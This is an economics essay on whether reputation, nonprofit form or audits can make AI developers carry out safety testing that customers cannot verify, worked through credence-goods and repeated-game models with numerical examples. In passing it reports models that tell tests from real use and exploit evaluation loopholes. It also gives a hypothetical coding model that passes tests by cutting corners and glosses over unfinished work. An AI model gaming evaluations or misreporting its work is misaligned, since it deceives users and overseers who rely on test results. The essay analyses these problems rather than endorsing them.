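# Whether reputation can make for-profit AI developers deliver safety that outsiders cannot check

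## What outsiders cannot check, and what could keep a developer honest

Companies that build advanced AI systems do much of their safety work where outsiders cannot see it. They test models before release, monitor what those models do inside the company, and protect the trained model files from theft. A company could save money and time by doing less of this work, often without its customers or regulators knowing. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in hospitals, nursing homes and car repair, and they disagree about what keeps a seller honest when buyers cannot check.

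A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, is an example from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework prescribes at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work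 independently over long periods), and that it had not found that ability in testing.

A bank deciding whether to let this model work on its software can read OpenAI's published safety report, but it cannot see how the company ran the tests. Even full test records might not be enough for the bank to decide, because OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

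A regulator is only somewhat better placed to check. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they have. Penalties can run into millions of dollars. But OpenAI wrote the framework, described its wording as "ambiguous", and decided for itself whether the model met the condition. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Five months later, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts still questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* extends the familiar complaint that developers judge their own compliance, adding that they also write the standards.

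Nobody in this dispute showed that OpenAI had skipped a test, and the company may well have done everything it described. But a company that had skipped half its tests could have published the same statement.

### When buyers learn what they bought

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, take the basic scheme from Phillip Nelson (1970). Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect them in the store. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer has to open the bottle to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work exactly as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. Similarly, a patient can lose a healthy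 appendix without knowing it was healthy, another example in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*.

Buyers can easily check some AI safety work. A company on a free trial can ask a model for help with a phishing email and see whether it refuses, so refusals of plainly harmful requests are close to a search good. The trial is much less likely to show whether a determined attacker could get past those refusals after a week of trying. Reliability is mostly an experience good, because after a few months of use a firm knows roughly how often the model invents a citation or breaks working code.

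Pre-release testing is a credence good. A model tested for two months and one tested for two days can behave identically for nearly every customer, until a rare situation arises that the longer tests would have caught. Customers see even less of internal monitoring, the checks a developer runs on models working inside its own offices. They also see less of the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Even if a developer guards the weights badly, customers may notice nothing.

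Published safety reports are of limited help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. They propose four levels of assurance for independent audits, but judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now even experts whom the developer lets in cannot check some of its safety work.

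A bad outcome is also weaker evidence of skimping on safety than it looks, because a model can misbehave even if its developer tested it carefully. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Careless developers will also be lucky enough to avoid failures in some years.

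Like a mechanic who decides what a car needs and then sells the repair, OpenAI had a financial stake in its own judgment about GPT-5.3-Codex. It decided how much protection the model required and would have had to pay for more.

Even a buyer who knows that quality is poor may be unable to prove it in court. Suppose a software firm finds, after half a year, that a coding model has become careless. It passes tests by cutting corners and glosses over what it left undone. The firm's engineers all agree about this, and the firm can switch to a rival. But it would have a hard time winning a lawsuit, because "takes proper care" is harder to write into a contract than a guaranteed uptime.

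Quality is unverifiable when nobody can prove it to a court or a regulator, so no contract can enforce it. This includes both internal monitoring, which customers never see, and the carelessness that the software firm sees but cannot prove. The two call for different remedies, because a customer who sees poor quality can at least leave.

### Contract failure and the nonprofit answer

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for markets where buyers cannot judge quality and sellers can therefore cheat them. For example, a nursing home could cut its night staff, and a daughter who pays the bills from another city might never find out. If the owners can keep the savings, she has reason to suspect that they will make the cut. She might reasonably prefer a home whose managers cannot keep the savings.

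Under the non-distribution constraint in nonprofit law, a nonprofit may not pay its profits to the people who control it. Hwang and Lund (2025) explain in *Nonprofit Enterprise* that a nonprofit may still make a profit, and many do. It generally puts the money back into its work, and its managers may receive salaries, benefits and limited performance pay. Hansmann argued that the constraint removes much of the reason to cheat, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) later used this idea to explain why an entrepreneur would choose the nonprofit form.

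Contract failure does not seem to be the whole explanation of where nonprofits appear. Hwang and Lund point out in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients are poor judges of dentistry. Nonprofits still dominate higher education, even though university rankings now give students plenty of information. These examples do not show that the nonprofit form fails to restrain cheating in the organizations that adopt it.

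*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) raises a more damaging objection, which is that poor quality takes less effort as well as less money, so nonprofit managers can gain from it even though they cannot keep any profit. On this account both kinds of firm will cheat, and the nonprofit label does not signal quality either, because consumers usually cannot tell which sellers are trustworthy. AI developers are probably tempted more by speed than by leisure. Researchers can want to be first with a new model for reasons unrelated to dividends, and the non-distribution constraint does not remove those reasons.

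### Who owns the leading developers

Shareholders of an ordinary for-profit company elect its directors and share in its profits, while a nonprofit has no shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company, an arrangement known as an enterprise foundation. The brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk are controlled this way.

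In late 2026 the leading American developers stood as follows:

- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a PBC in which a trust elects most of the board.
- OpenAI is a PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.
- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit company.
- Meta is a conventional for-profit company too.
- xAI, once a PBC, is part of Elon Musk's for-profit rocket company SpaceX, with which it merged early in the year, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples* (2026) reported.

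None of these companies is a nonprofit, though people easily mistake a PBC for one. The form changes what directors must weigh, but it doesn't limit the profits shareholders can receive. Hwang and Lund count Anthropic among "nonprofit enterprises", next to Carlsberg, but that stretches the term. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's shares carry no right to the company's profits.

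OpenAI comes closest to Hansmann's idea, but the non-distribution constraint applied to only about a quarter of its equity when the company reorganized in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at that time at 26%. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

Both companies' structures give a say to people other than investors. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, though on most other shareholder votes the seven founders hold 50.1% through a company of their own. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors and can replace them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganization, says the most important concession is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when making safety and security decisions. A committee of the Foundation's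 board can also halt a release, and its chair testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain adds that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted, or how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". A customer relying on this arrangement therefore has to take part of it on trust, much as with the testing.

### Why a seller might stay honest anyway

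Reputation needs no special legal form. It consists of what buyers expect of a seller based on its past conduct, and the future sales that depend on that expectation.

A shopkeeper who sells honey could thin it with syrup, and nobody could tell by looking at the jar. Pure honey earns her 10 dollars a week from one customer, and thinning it would bring in 15 dollars more. If the customer is a tourist on the last day of a holiday, she makes more money by thinning it. But a neighbor who usually buys honey every week would taste the difference at home and never return. The shopkeeper would then be 15 dollars ahead after the first week, 5 ahead after the second, and worse off from the third week on than if she had been honest. Game theorists call her dealings with the neighbor a repeated game, in which the same people deal with each other again and again and each can base today's behavior on what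 the other did before.

This works only under certain conditions. If the neighbor needs a year to notice the syrup, the shopkeeper will have gained 780 dollars by then, and it would take another 78 weeks of lost sales to cancel that gain. If she expects to go bankrupt next month, losing later sales hardly matters to her. If competition has pushed the price of pure honey down to what it costs her, she has no future profit to protect. And if hers is the only honey in town, the neighbor may complain but keep buying.

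Honey is an experience good because the neighbor can judge it once he tastes it. With a credence good, such as a mechanic's repair, customers lack the expertise to judge what they bought even afterward. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market for such services and shows that it has no equilibrium in which every seller is honest. This result counts against relying on reputation alone for AI safety, but the assumption that customers can never judge the service is probably too pessimistic for AI. Some developers' lapses do come out through former employees, journalists and watchdog groups, which puts AI safety somewhere between an experience good and a credence good.

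### Four positions, and what they disagree about

The answers to the problem come down to four:

1. Legal form can protect hidden quality, because people who cannot take profits out of an organization have less to gain from cutting corners.
2. Reputation can do it for an ordinary for-profit company, because its owners stand to lose years of future profit if customers find out.
3. Legal form and customers' reactions have to work together, because results reveal so little about effort that customers must punish bad results whoever owns the developer.
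4. Neither is enough without outside checks, such as the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because much of the possible damage is external harm, which falls on people who neither buy nor sell the system.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for reputation depends on lapses coming to light reasonably soon, and on customers responding by paying less, buying less or leaving, which economists call customer sanctions. A bank might drop a developer whose model damaged the bank's own software, but it is less clear that the bank would do so over a lapse that endangered only strangers.

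A government department or a cloud company that spends billions may be able to demand to see a developer's test records, which a small firm cannot do. But a developer that depends on a few such buyers may come to care about little besides what they want.

It is also unclear whether developers will keep their mission goals and legal forms once these become expensive. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation before it faced that test, with so little notice that one of Musk's own lawyers later still described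 it as one.

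## The case for nonprofit form: less to gain from cutting hidden quality

Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) starts from the textbook case for profit-seeking firms, which assumes that buyers can compare offers, agree on clear terms, and tell afterward whether the seller kept to them. Nursing-home patients often cannot do this, because many are too frail to judge their care or press a complaint. Hwang and Lund (2025) add, following Hansmann, that the bill often goes to an insurer with less at stake in the quality of care.

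In addition to the ordinary bargain, a nonprofit offers buyers who cannot check quality a legal commitment to spend all its earnings on its services. Hansmann acknowledged that managers may run a nonprofit wastefully because it has no shareholders watching them, but he argued that in some markets the reassurance outweighs the waste.

The argument works best for gifts. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and cannot see whether the food arrives. Hansmann distinguished "donative" nonprofits, which are funded by gifts, from "commercial" ones, which are funded by what they charge. In a reply to a critic, he stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services that commercial nonprofits typically provide. Ellman (1982) went further in *Another Theory of Nonprofit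 Corporations*, arguing that contract failure explains only the nonprofits that serve donors.

An AI developer selling subscriptions is on the commercial side of this line, where the case for nonprofit form is weaker. Hansmann also thought that buyers of medicines needed little protection, because each purchase is small and switching is easy. Many AI customers also make small purchases and can switch easily, but a bank that has built its software around one model would find switching hard.

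Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why a founder who likes money would give up the right to take it out of the company. Their model has a paying customer, so it fits AI better than the famine-relief case does. It applies even if the customer can recognize poor quality, as long as they can't prove it in court.

### Form first, then price, then quality

In the model, the founder first chooses a legal form, then sells one unit of the product and collects the price, and finally decides how much unverifiable quality to deliver. The customer has no legal remedy if that quality is low.

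Customers foresee all this and pay according to the quality they expect:

P = z − m(Q − q̂)

Here Q is a benchmark level of quality, z is what customers would pay for it, and q̂ is the quality they expect. The price drops by m for each unit by which q̂ falls short of Q, where m is the willingness to pay for hidden quality.

Delivering quality q costs c(q) in cash, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. Each unit of shortfall also harms the founder personally, by an amount b. The harm may be a troubled conscience or damage to a reputation that the founder values for reasons other than profit.

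A for-profit founder can take profit as cash, while a nonprofit founder can take it only as perks such as better offices, longer vacations and generous benefits. Most people would rather have the cash, so a dollar of profit is worth only δ dollars to the nonprofit founder, where δ is less than 1.

With the price already in hand, a for-profit founder weighs the cash cost of one more unit of quality, c′(q), against the personal cost it avoids, b. It pays to keep adding quality until the two are equal:

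c′(q) = b

For a nonprofit founder the same unit uses up money that would otherwise have gone on perquisites, so it costs only δ times as much. The founder stops where δc′(q) = b, or

c′(q) = b/δ

Because δ is less than 1, b/δ is larger than b, so the nonprofit founder chooses higher quality. Customers expect this and pay the nonprofit more. In the model, nonprofit status raises quality by reducing what the founder gains from skimping, without making the founder more ethical.

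Suppose a founder sells a coding model to a bank, with money in millions of dollars. Let c(q) = q²/2, so that the next unit of quality costs q. Let δ = 0.5, z = 50, b = 1 and Q = 3. The for-profit delivers quality 1 and the nonprofit delivers quality 2. Which form leaves the founder better off depends on m:

| | For-profit, m = 10 | Nonprofit, m = 10 | For-profit, m = 20 | Nonprofit, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
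| Quality delivered | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Price | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Cash cost of quality | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Profit | 29.5 | 38 | 9.5 | 28 |
| Worth of that profit to the founder | 29.5 | 19 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Personal cost of the shortfall | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Founder's total | 27.5 | 18 | 7.5 | 13 |

At m = 10 the nonprofit makes more profit, but the founder loses half the value of that profit and would do better with a for-profit. At m = 20 the for-profit's price has fallen so far that the founder does better with a nonprofit even after that loss. The two forms are equally good for the founder at m = 16.3.

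The general condition for choosing nonprofit form, with n for the nonprofit's quality and f for the for-profit's, is Glaeser and Shleifer's inequality (3):

(b + m)(n − f) − (c(n) − c(f)) > (1 − δ)(z − m(Q − n) − c(n))

The left side is what a for-profit founder would gain by credibly promising the nonprofit's quality, and the right side is what a nonprofit founder loses by taking profit as perquisites. In the example, when m rises from 10 to 20, the left side rises from 9.5 to 19.5 and the right side falls from 19 to 14.

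Proposition 2(A) in the article mistakenly reverses this result, putting nonprofits below the cut-off and for-profits above it. Inequality (3), the discussion after the proposition and the proof in the appendix all have nonprofit form winning when buyers care a lot about hidden quality. The printed formula for the cut-off also has a sign error and would give 15 here.

Trust explains only part of the shift toward nonprofit form. Between m = 10 and m = 20, the left side of the inequality rises by 10 and the right side falls by 5. The right side falls because a higher m lowers the price of anything below the benchmark, which leaves less profit to lose value when taken as perquisites.

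### What the form depends on

Nonprofit form multiplies a founder's concern for quality but cannot create it. If b is zero, b/δ is also zero, and both founders in the example deliver no hidden quality. The form therefore does little to restrain a founder who is indifferent to safety, though such a founder has no reason to choose it. Under a technical condition on costs, Glaeser and Shleifer expect founders who care more about quality to prefer nonprofit form, and they suggest that choosing it could therefore signal concern that customers cannot observe directly.

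*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* rejects the idea that nonprofit form signals trustworthiness, partly because an untrustworthy and inefficient provider loses even less by giving up profits than a trustworthy one does. It also objects that poor quality saves effort as well as money. Suppose, in the example, that half the cost of quality is cash and half is the founder's own effort. Nonprofit form gives the founder less reason to save cash, but no less reason to save effort. The nonprofit's quality then falls from 2 to about 1.33, while the for-profit's stays at 1. If the whole cost were effort, the two would be equal. The nonprofit's advantage therefore shrinks, but it disappears only if skimping saves no money. Skimping on AI tests does save money, since they take computing power and staff.

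Customers also have to know a developer's legal form. Suppose that at m = 20 the bank ignores legal form and pays every developer 10, the price of for-profit quality. A nonprofit founder would still deliver quality 2, because the price does not affect the choice of quality, but would get 3 instead of 13. A for-profit founder gets 7.5, so a founder comparing these payoffs would choose the for-profit form. Nonprofit form would still raise quality if a philanthropist or a government insisted on it.

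Customers may not pay this much attention. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund suspect that people choosing a hospital care far more about how close it is, which doctors work there and whether it takes their insurance. They also cite Malani and David (2008), who studied which nonprofits mention their status in advertising and argued that the status does not signal quality.

Businesses probably look more closely than patients do. They bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, says its president, Greg Brockman, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). But a purchasing department that reads the corporate documents still has to believe they make a difference and agree to pay more.

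The nonprofit form also has to last. Suppose the founder sells as a nonprofit for 30 at m = 20, converts the company to a for-profit, and then delivers quality 1. If the founder can keep the profit, this yields 27.5, compared with 13 from staying a nonprofit. Customers who expected the conversion would pay only 10. Glaeser and Shleifer considered American nonprofit status "pretty credible" here because the law restricts how a converted firm may use its profits, though they acknowledged some abuses. OpenAI's 2025 reorganization gives AI customers reason to ask how firm those restrictions are.

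High profits also discourage founders from choosing the nonprofit form, because the founder of a nonprofit loses part of the value of every dollar. If z doubles to 100 in the example, the cut-off rises from 16.3 to 33. A founder facing customers with m = 20 would then choose a for-profit, even though these customers care about hidden quality as much as before.

Perquisites can also be worth too little to make the nonprofit form attractive. Suppose the highest possible quality is 3 and a founder who already lives in luxury values another dollar of perquisites at 10 cents. At m = 20, this founder would deliver full quality as a nonprofit and collect 50, but would value the resulting profit at only 4.55. A for-profit founder would get 7.5. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

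### Why gifts raise quality

A gift to a for-profit company adds to the owner's cash but doesn't change the chosen quality, which still satisfies c′(q) = b. For a gift to a nonprofit, Glaeser and Shleifer drop the assumption that every dollar of perquisites is worth the same. Each additional dollar is instead worth less to the founder, as a fifth nice office would be worth less than the first. The more perquisites the founder already has, the less he gives up by spending the next dollar on quality.

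In the earlier example, the nonprofit at m = 10 makes a profit of 38. If an extra dollar of perquisites is worth 19 divided by the amount the founder already has, then at 38 it is worth 50 cents, as before, and quality is 2. If a donor then gives 11.5 with no conditions attached, perquisites come to 57 once prices adjust, an extra dollar is worth 33 cents, and quality rises to 3. The customer correctly expects the improvement and pays 50 instead of 40.

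This explains how a donor who cannot write a contract for better quality can still buy some. It also gives donors a reason to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction. But they will stop giving once the organization is rich enough, because another gift would barely change its behavior. In the model, donations fall by one dollar for every dollar of income the nonprofit gains from elsewhere. The youth service organization City Year at first had great difficulty finding private donors, which Glaeser and Shleifer attribute to its large public funding.

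By the same arithmetic, a nonprofit that is short of money loses what made it safer to deal with, which is a less comfortable result for AI. If the nonprofit in the example loses 10.5 of income instead of receiving a gift, its perquisites shrink to 19 and an extra dollar is worth a full dollar again. Quality falls to 1, the same as the for-profit's.

### A developer that needs vast capital

Unlike Glaeser and Shleifer's founder, a leading AI developer cannot start selling without first raising money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $15 billion in November, half of what it first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. CNBC expected Anthropic's public share sale to raise more than $80 billion.

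People invest tens of billions of dollars in return for a share of future profits, which a nonprofit cannot sell. Gifts on that scale are hard to imagine. OpenAI's own Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The difficulty with very profitable firms applies to OpenAI even though it is losing money. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Founders choose a legal form with the company's whole future in mind, however, and investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion evidently expect very large profits. Meanwhile, its losses put it in the position of the nonprofit that is short of money, where every dollar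 saved on testing counts in full. On this model, nonprofit form does little to restrain a developer that needs a lot of capital while money is short, and its founders have little reason to keep the form if they expect large profits later.

A developer can instead combine nonprofit control with outside investors. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit. Such a cap weakens the temptation to skimp on safety only when profits are large enough to reach it, because below the cap investors gain from savings as they would in any for-profit company.

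Partial ownership by a nonprofit also does little to raise quality if it only changes who gets the money. Suppose a saved dollar is worth a full dollar to investors and staff and 50 cents to the nonprofit, and whoever decides on quality uses the average, weighted by ownership. With a 26% nonprofit stake, like that of the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, that average is 87 cents. Quality in the example is then 1.15, only slightly above the ordinary for-profit's 1.

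Even 50 cents may be too low a value for the nonprofit's share. EconoTimes puts the Foundation's interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Its directors cannot keep that money for themselves, but if they care about what the Foundation could do with it, they have a reason to worry that delaying a release would lower OpenAI's value.

Control could matter much more than the ownership share. If OpenAI's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety, the money saved by cutting tests should not affect those decisions, whoever owns the stock. Glaeser and Shleifer similarly argue that nonprofit boards protect quality best when their members cannot enjoy perks or do not want them. Anthropic's trustees come close to this because they have no financial interest in the company.

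However, directors and trustees do not run the tests. The staff who do often own shares, so they gain personally from company profit in a way that a nonprofit's staff would not. OpenAI's stock awards to employees came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

Foundation-controlled companies such as Novo Nordisk are weak evidence that customers pay for the reassurance of nonprofit control. Hansmann himself later found, with Steen Thomsen, that foundation-owned Danish firms mostly sell goods that customers can judge reasonably well. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Hwang and Lund, that the founders' motives probably had little to do with reassuring consumers.

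Nonprofit form is also an expensive way to win trust. If a contract could enforce quality 2 at m = 20, a for-profit founder would end up with 27, compared with the nonprofit founder's 13. The founder could therefore pay up to 14 for a way to prove quality to outsiders. Diamond sellers use a cheaper arrangement, remaining for-profit companies but often having their stones certified by the Gemological Institute of America, which Glaeser and Shleifer note is a nonprofit. A certifier of AI systems would need far less capital than a developer, so nonprofit form would cost it much less, but the arrangement would work only if the certifier could check the developer's work.

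## The case for for-profit reputation: future sales as a bond

The founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model sells to each customer only once. AI developers mostly sell subscriptions and metered access, so a customer who feels cheated can stop paying next month. Those later payments work like a bond that the seller forfeits by cheating. If the bond is large enough, an ordinary for-profit company may deliver hidden quality without its owners giving up any profit.

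### Why an honest price has to exceed cost

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when repeat business alone can keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promise and that the seller does not value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers share information perfectly, so if a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period. After that, no buyer in their model ever trusts that seller again for anything they cannot check in advance.

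Even this is not enough if competition has pushed the price down to cost, as could happen with the honey. The price has to be far enough above cost that the lost profits outweigh the one-time saving. Klein and Leffler compare the extra amount to "protection money" that buyers pay to get what the seller promised.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1983, calculated how large the extra must be:

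p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here c(q) is the cost of quality q, q₀ is the lowest quality that anyone can sell, and r is the interest rate per period. Suppose a well-tested model costs 60 million dollars a year to supply, a barely tested one costs 20 million, and the interest rate is 10%. The premium over cost is then 10% of the 40 million difference, or 4 million, so the price is 64 million. At that price, a developer that skimps makes 44 million once and then loses its customers, while one that keeps its promise makes 4 million this year and every year after, which is also worth 44 million today. At any lower price, skimping is more profitable.

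Rivals do not undercut this price, because buyers who understand the seller's temptation refuse a cheaper offer. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to prove itself by selling good work at the price of bad work. It loses 40 million in its first year, which equals the value of earning 4 million a year from then on, so over its whole life it makes no more than a normal return.

In Klein and Leffler's model, competition pushes sellers to spend their extra profit on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. A costly celebrity endorsement can therefore reassure buyers even if the celebrity has never used the product, because the seller can recover the fee only through years of sales.

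Equipment and long supply contracts can serve the same purpose if the seller cannot easily get the money back. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. It would still owe most of that money if its customers left, though it might be able to reduce the loss by renting the capacity to someone else while computing power is scarce. Large fixed payments also make bankruptcy more likely, and a company that may go bankrupt has less reason to protect its future sales.

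Cheating is more profitable when a seller can expand cheaply before buyers notice. Klein and Leffler calculate that at 5% interest, some price will keep sellers honest as long as a cheater would not increase output by more than 20 times. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but serving it to customers takes chips and electricity, so a sudden expansion on that scale is unlikely.

A company with many products also has more to lose if customers let down by one product buy less of the others. After a safety lapse at Google DeepMind, Alphabet could lose cloud customers as well as AI customers, while Anthropic sells little besides AI.

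Shapiro's formula also shows how a legal minimum can support reputation. If the law forced every developer to spend at least 40 million on its model, cheating would save only 20 million and the necessary extra would fall from 4 million to 2 million. However, the law can raise the minimum only for work a regulator can check. Klein and Leffler similarly warn that regulators, like private parties to a contract, have to define good performance in a way they can enforce.

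### The argument as developers make it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that safety work helps the company sell. He told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (Semafor, 2025) summarizes his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in a talk at Stanford, "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (*Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, The Stanford Daily, 2026).

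There is some evidence for this. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it toward Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Claude cost considerably more than rivals' models at the time, and Kahn thinks customers paid the premium largely for better performance, above all at coding. The reason for the premium matters little to Klein and Leffler's argument, in which any profit on future sales can serve as a bond if customers would stop buying after a lapse.

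But these customers mostly pay for qualities they can see for themselves. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers ask whether the model does what they asked it to do. They will find out within weeks, but a developer could satisfy them on that question while neglecting work they never see.

Some safety measures also reduce sales. Daniela Amodei acknowledged at Stanford that it is uncomfortable to tell customers to wait for a model until security patching is done. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for four months. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

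Developers are probably less tempted to skimp on computing power for safety work than to avoid these delays. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion, so a scandal that wiped out 1% of that would cost shareholders more than $10 billion. A four-month head start over a rival could be worth far more than the safety computing bill, so the gain from cheating may be mostly time.

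### The same founder, selling again and again

Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, repeated Glaeser and Shleifer's model over infinitely many periods. In each period the founder chooses a legal form, the customer pays in advance, and the founder then chooses the quality. Unlike in the original model, the customer sees that quality before paying again. If it is as good as promised, the arrangement continues. If not, the customer from then on pays only for the quality the founder would deliver in a one-off sale.

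A for-profit founder who keeps a reputation can now count on being paid m more for each extra unit of quality. One more unit is therefore worth adding as long as it costs less than the higher price and the personal benefit together:

c′(q) = b + m

In the earlier bank example, with m = 10 and b = 1, this gives a quality of 11, compared with 1 in a one-off sale. The benchmark of 3 is only a reference point, so the bank pays more than z for quality above it. Above the benchmark, the founder's personal cost also becomes a benefit, which the table shows as a negative number. All amounts are in millions of dollars per period.

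| For-profit founder, m = 10 | Keeps the promise | Cheats once | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Price | 130 | 130 | 30 |
| Cash cost of quality | 60.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Personal cost of the shortfall | −8 | 2 | 2 |
| Founder's total | 77.5 | 127.5 | 27.5 |

The gain from cheating, B, is 127.5 − 77.5 = 50. The loss from punishment, L, is 77.5 − 27.5, also 50, but the founder bears it in every later period. A loss in the next period counts β times as much as one today, a loss in the period after that β² times as much, and so on. All the later losses together come to L(β + β² + β³ + …), which equals βL/(1 − β). Honesty pays if this is at least as large as the gain:

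B ≤ βL/(1 − β)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − β and collecting the terms with β gives

β ≥ B/(B + L)

For this founder, β must be at least 50/100 = 0.5. The shopkeeper who could gain 15 dollars by thinning her honey, but would lose 10 dollars a week afterward, needs a weekly β of at least 0.6. Shapiro's formula expresses the same condition as a price. His developer gains 40 by cheating and loses 4 a year, so β must be at least 40/44, which is the discount factor at 10% interest.

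A discount factor of 0.5 is easy to reach if a period is a year. At 10% interest, with a one-in-five chance each year that the company fails, the discount factor β is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the assumption that quality costs q²/2. If a founder caught cheating stays for-profit, B and L are then both m²/2, so they are equal however much the customer cares about quality. If quality costs q³/3 instead, β needs to be only about 0.41 at m = 10.

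### How patient the founder has to be

The first of Vlassopoulos's three results, using the same numbers as the example, is that if β is at least about 0.512, the founder always chooses a for-profit and delivers high quality, however much customers care about it. Reputation then makes a for-profit's promise of quality as believable as a nonprofit's, so the founder doesn't need to give up profit to be believed. At m = 10, a nonprofit with a good reputation would deliver slightly higher quality, 12 instead of 11, but its founder would end up with 43 instead of 77.5. At m = 20, where a nonprofit was the better choice for the founder in the one-off sale, the for-profit founder now gets 207.5 and the nonprofit founder 113.

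When β is between 0.5 and 0.512, only a nonprofit can sustain its best quality at some values of m above 16.3. This is because a for-profit founder caught cheating can come back as a nonprofit, which makes the punishment milder. At m = 20, that founder earns 13 a period instead of the 7.5 that a distrusted for-profit would earn. The gain from cheating (B) is then 200 and the loss in each later period (L) is 194.5, so β has to be at least 0.507. For a nonprofit founder, B and L are both 100, so 0.5 is enough. The for-profit's threshold is highest at m = 32.7, where it reaches 0.512.

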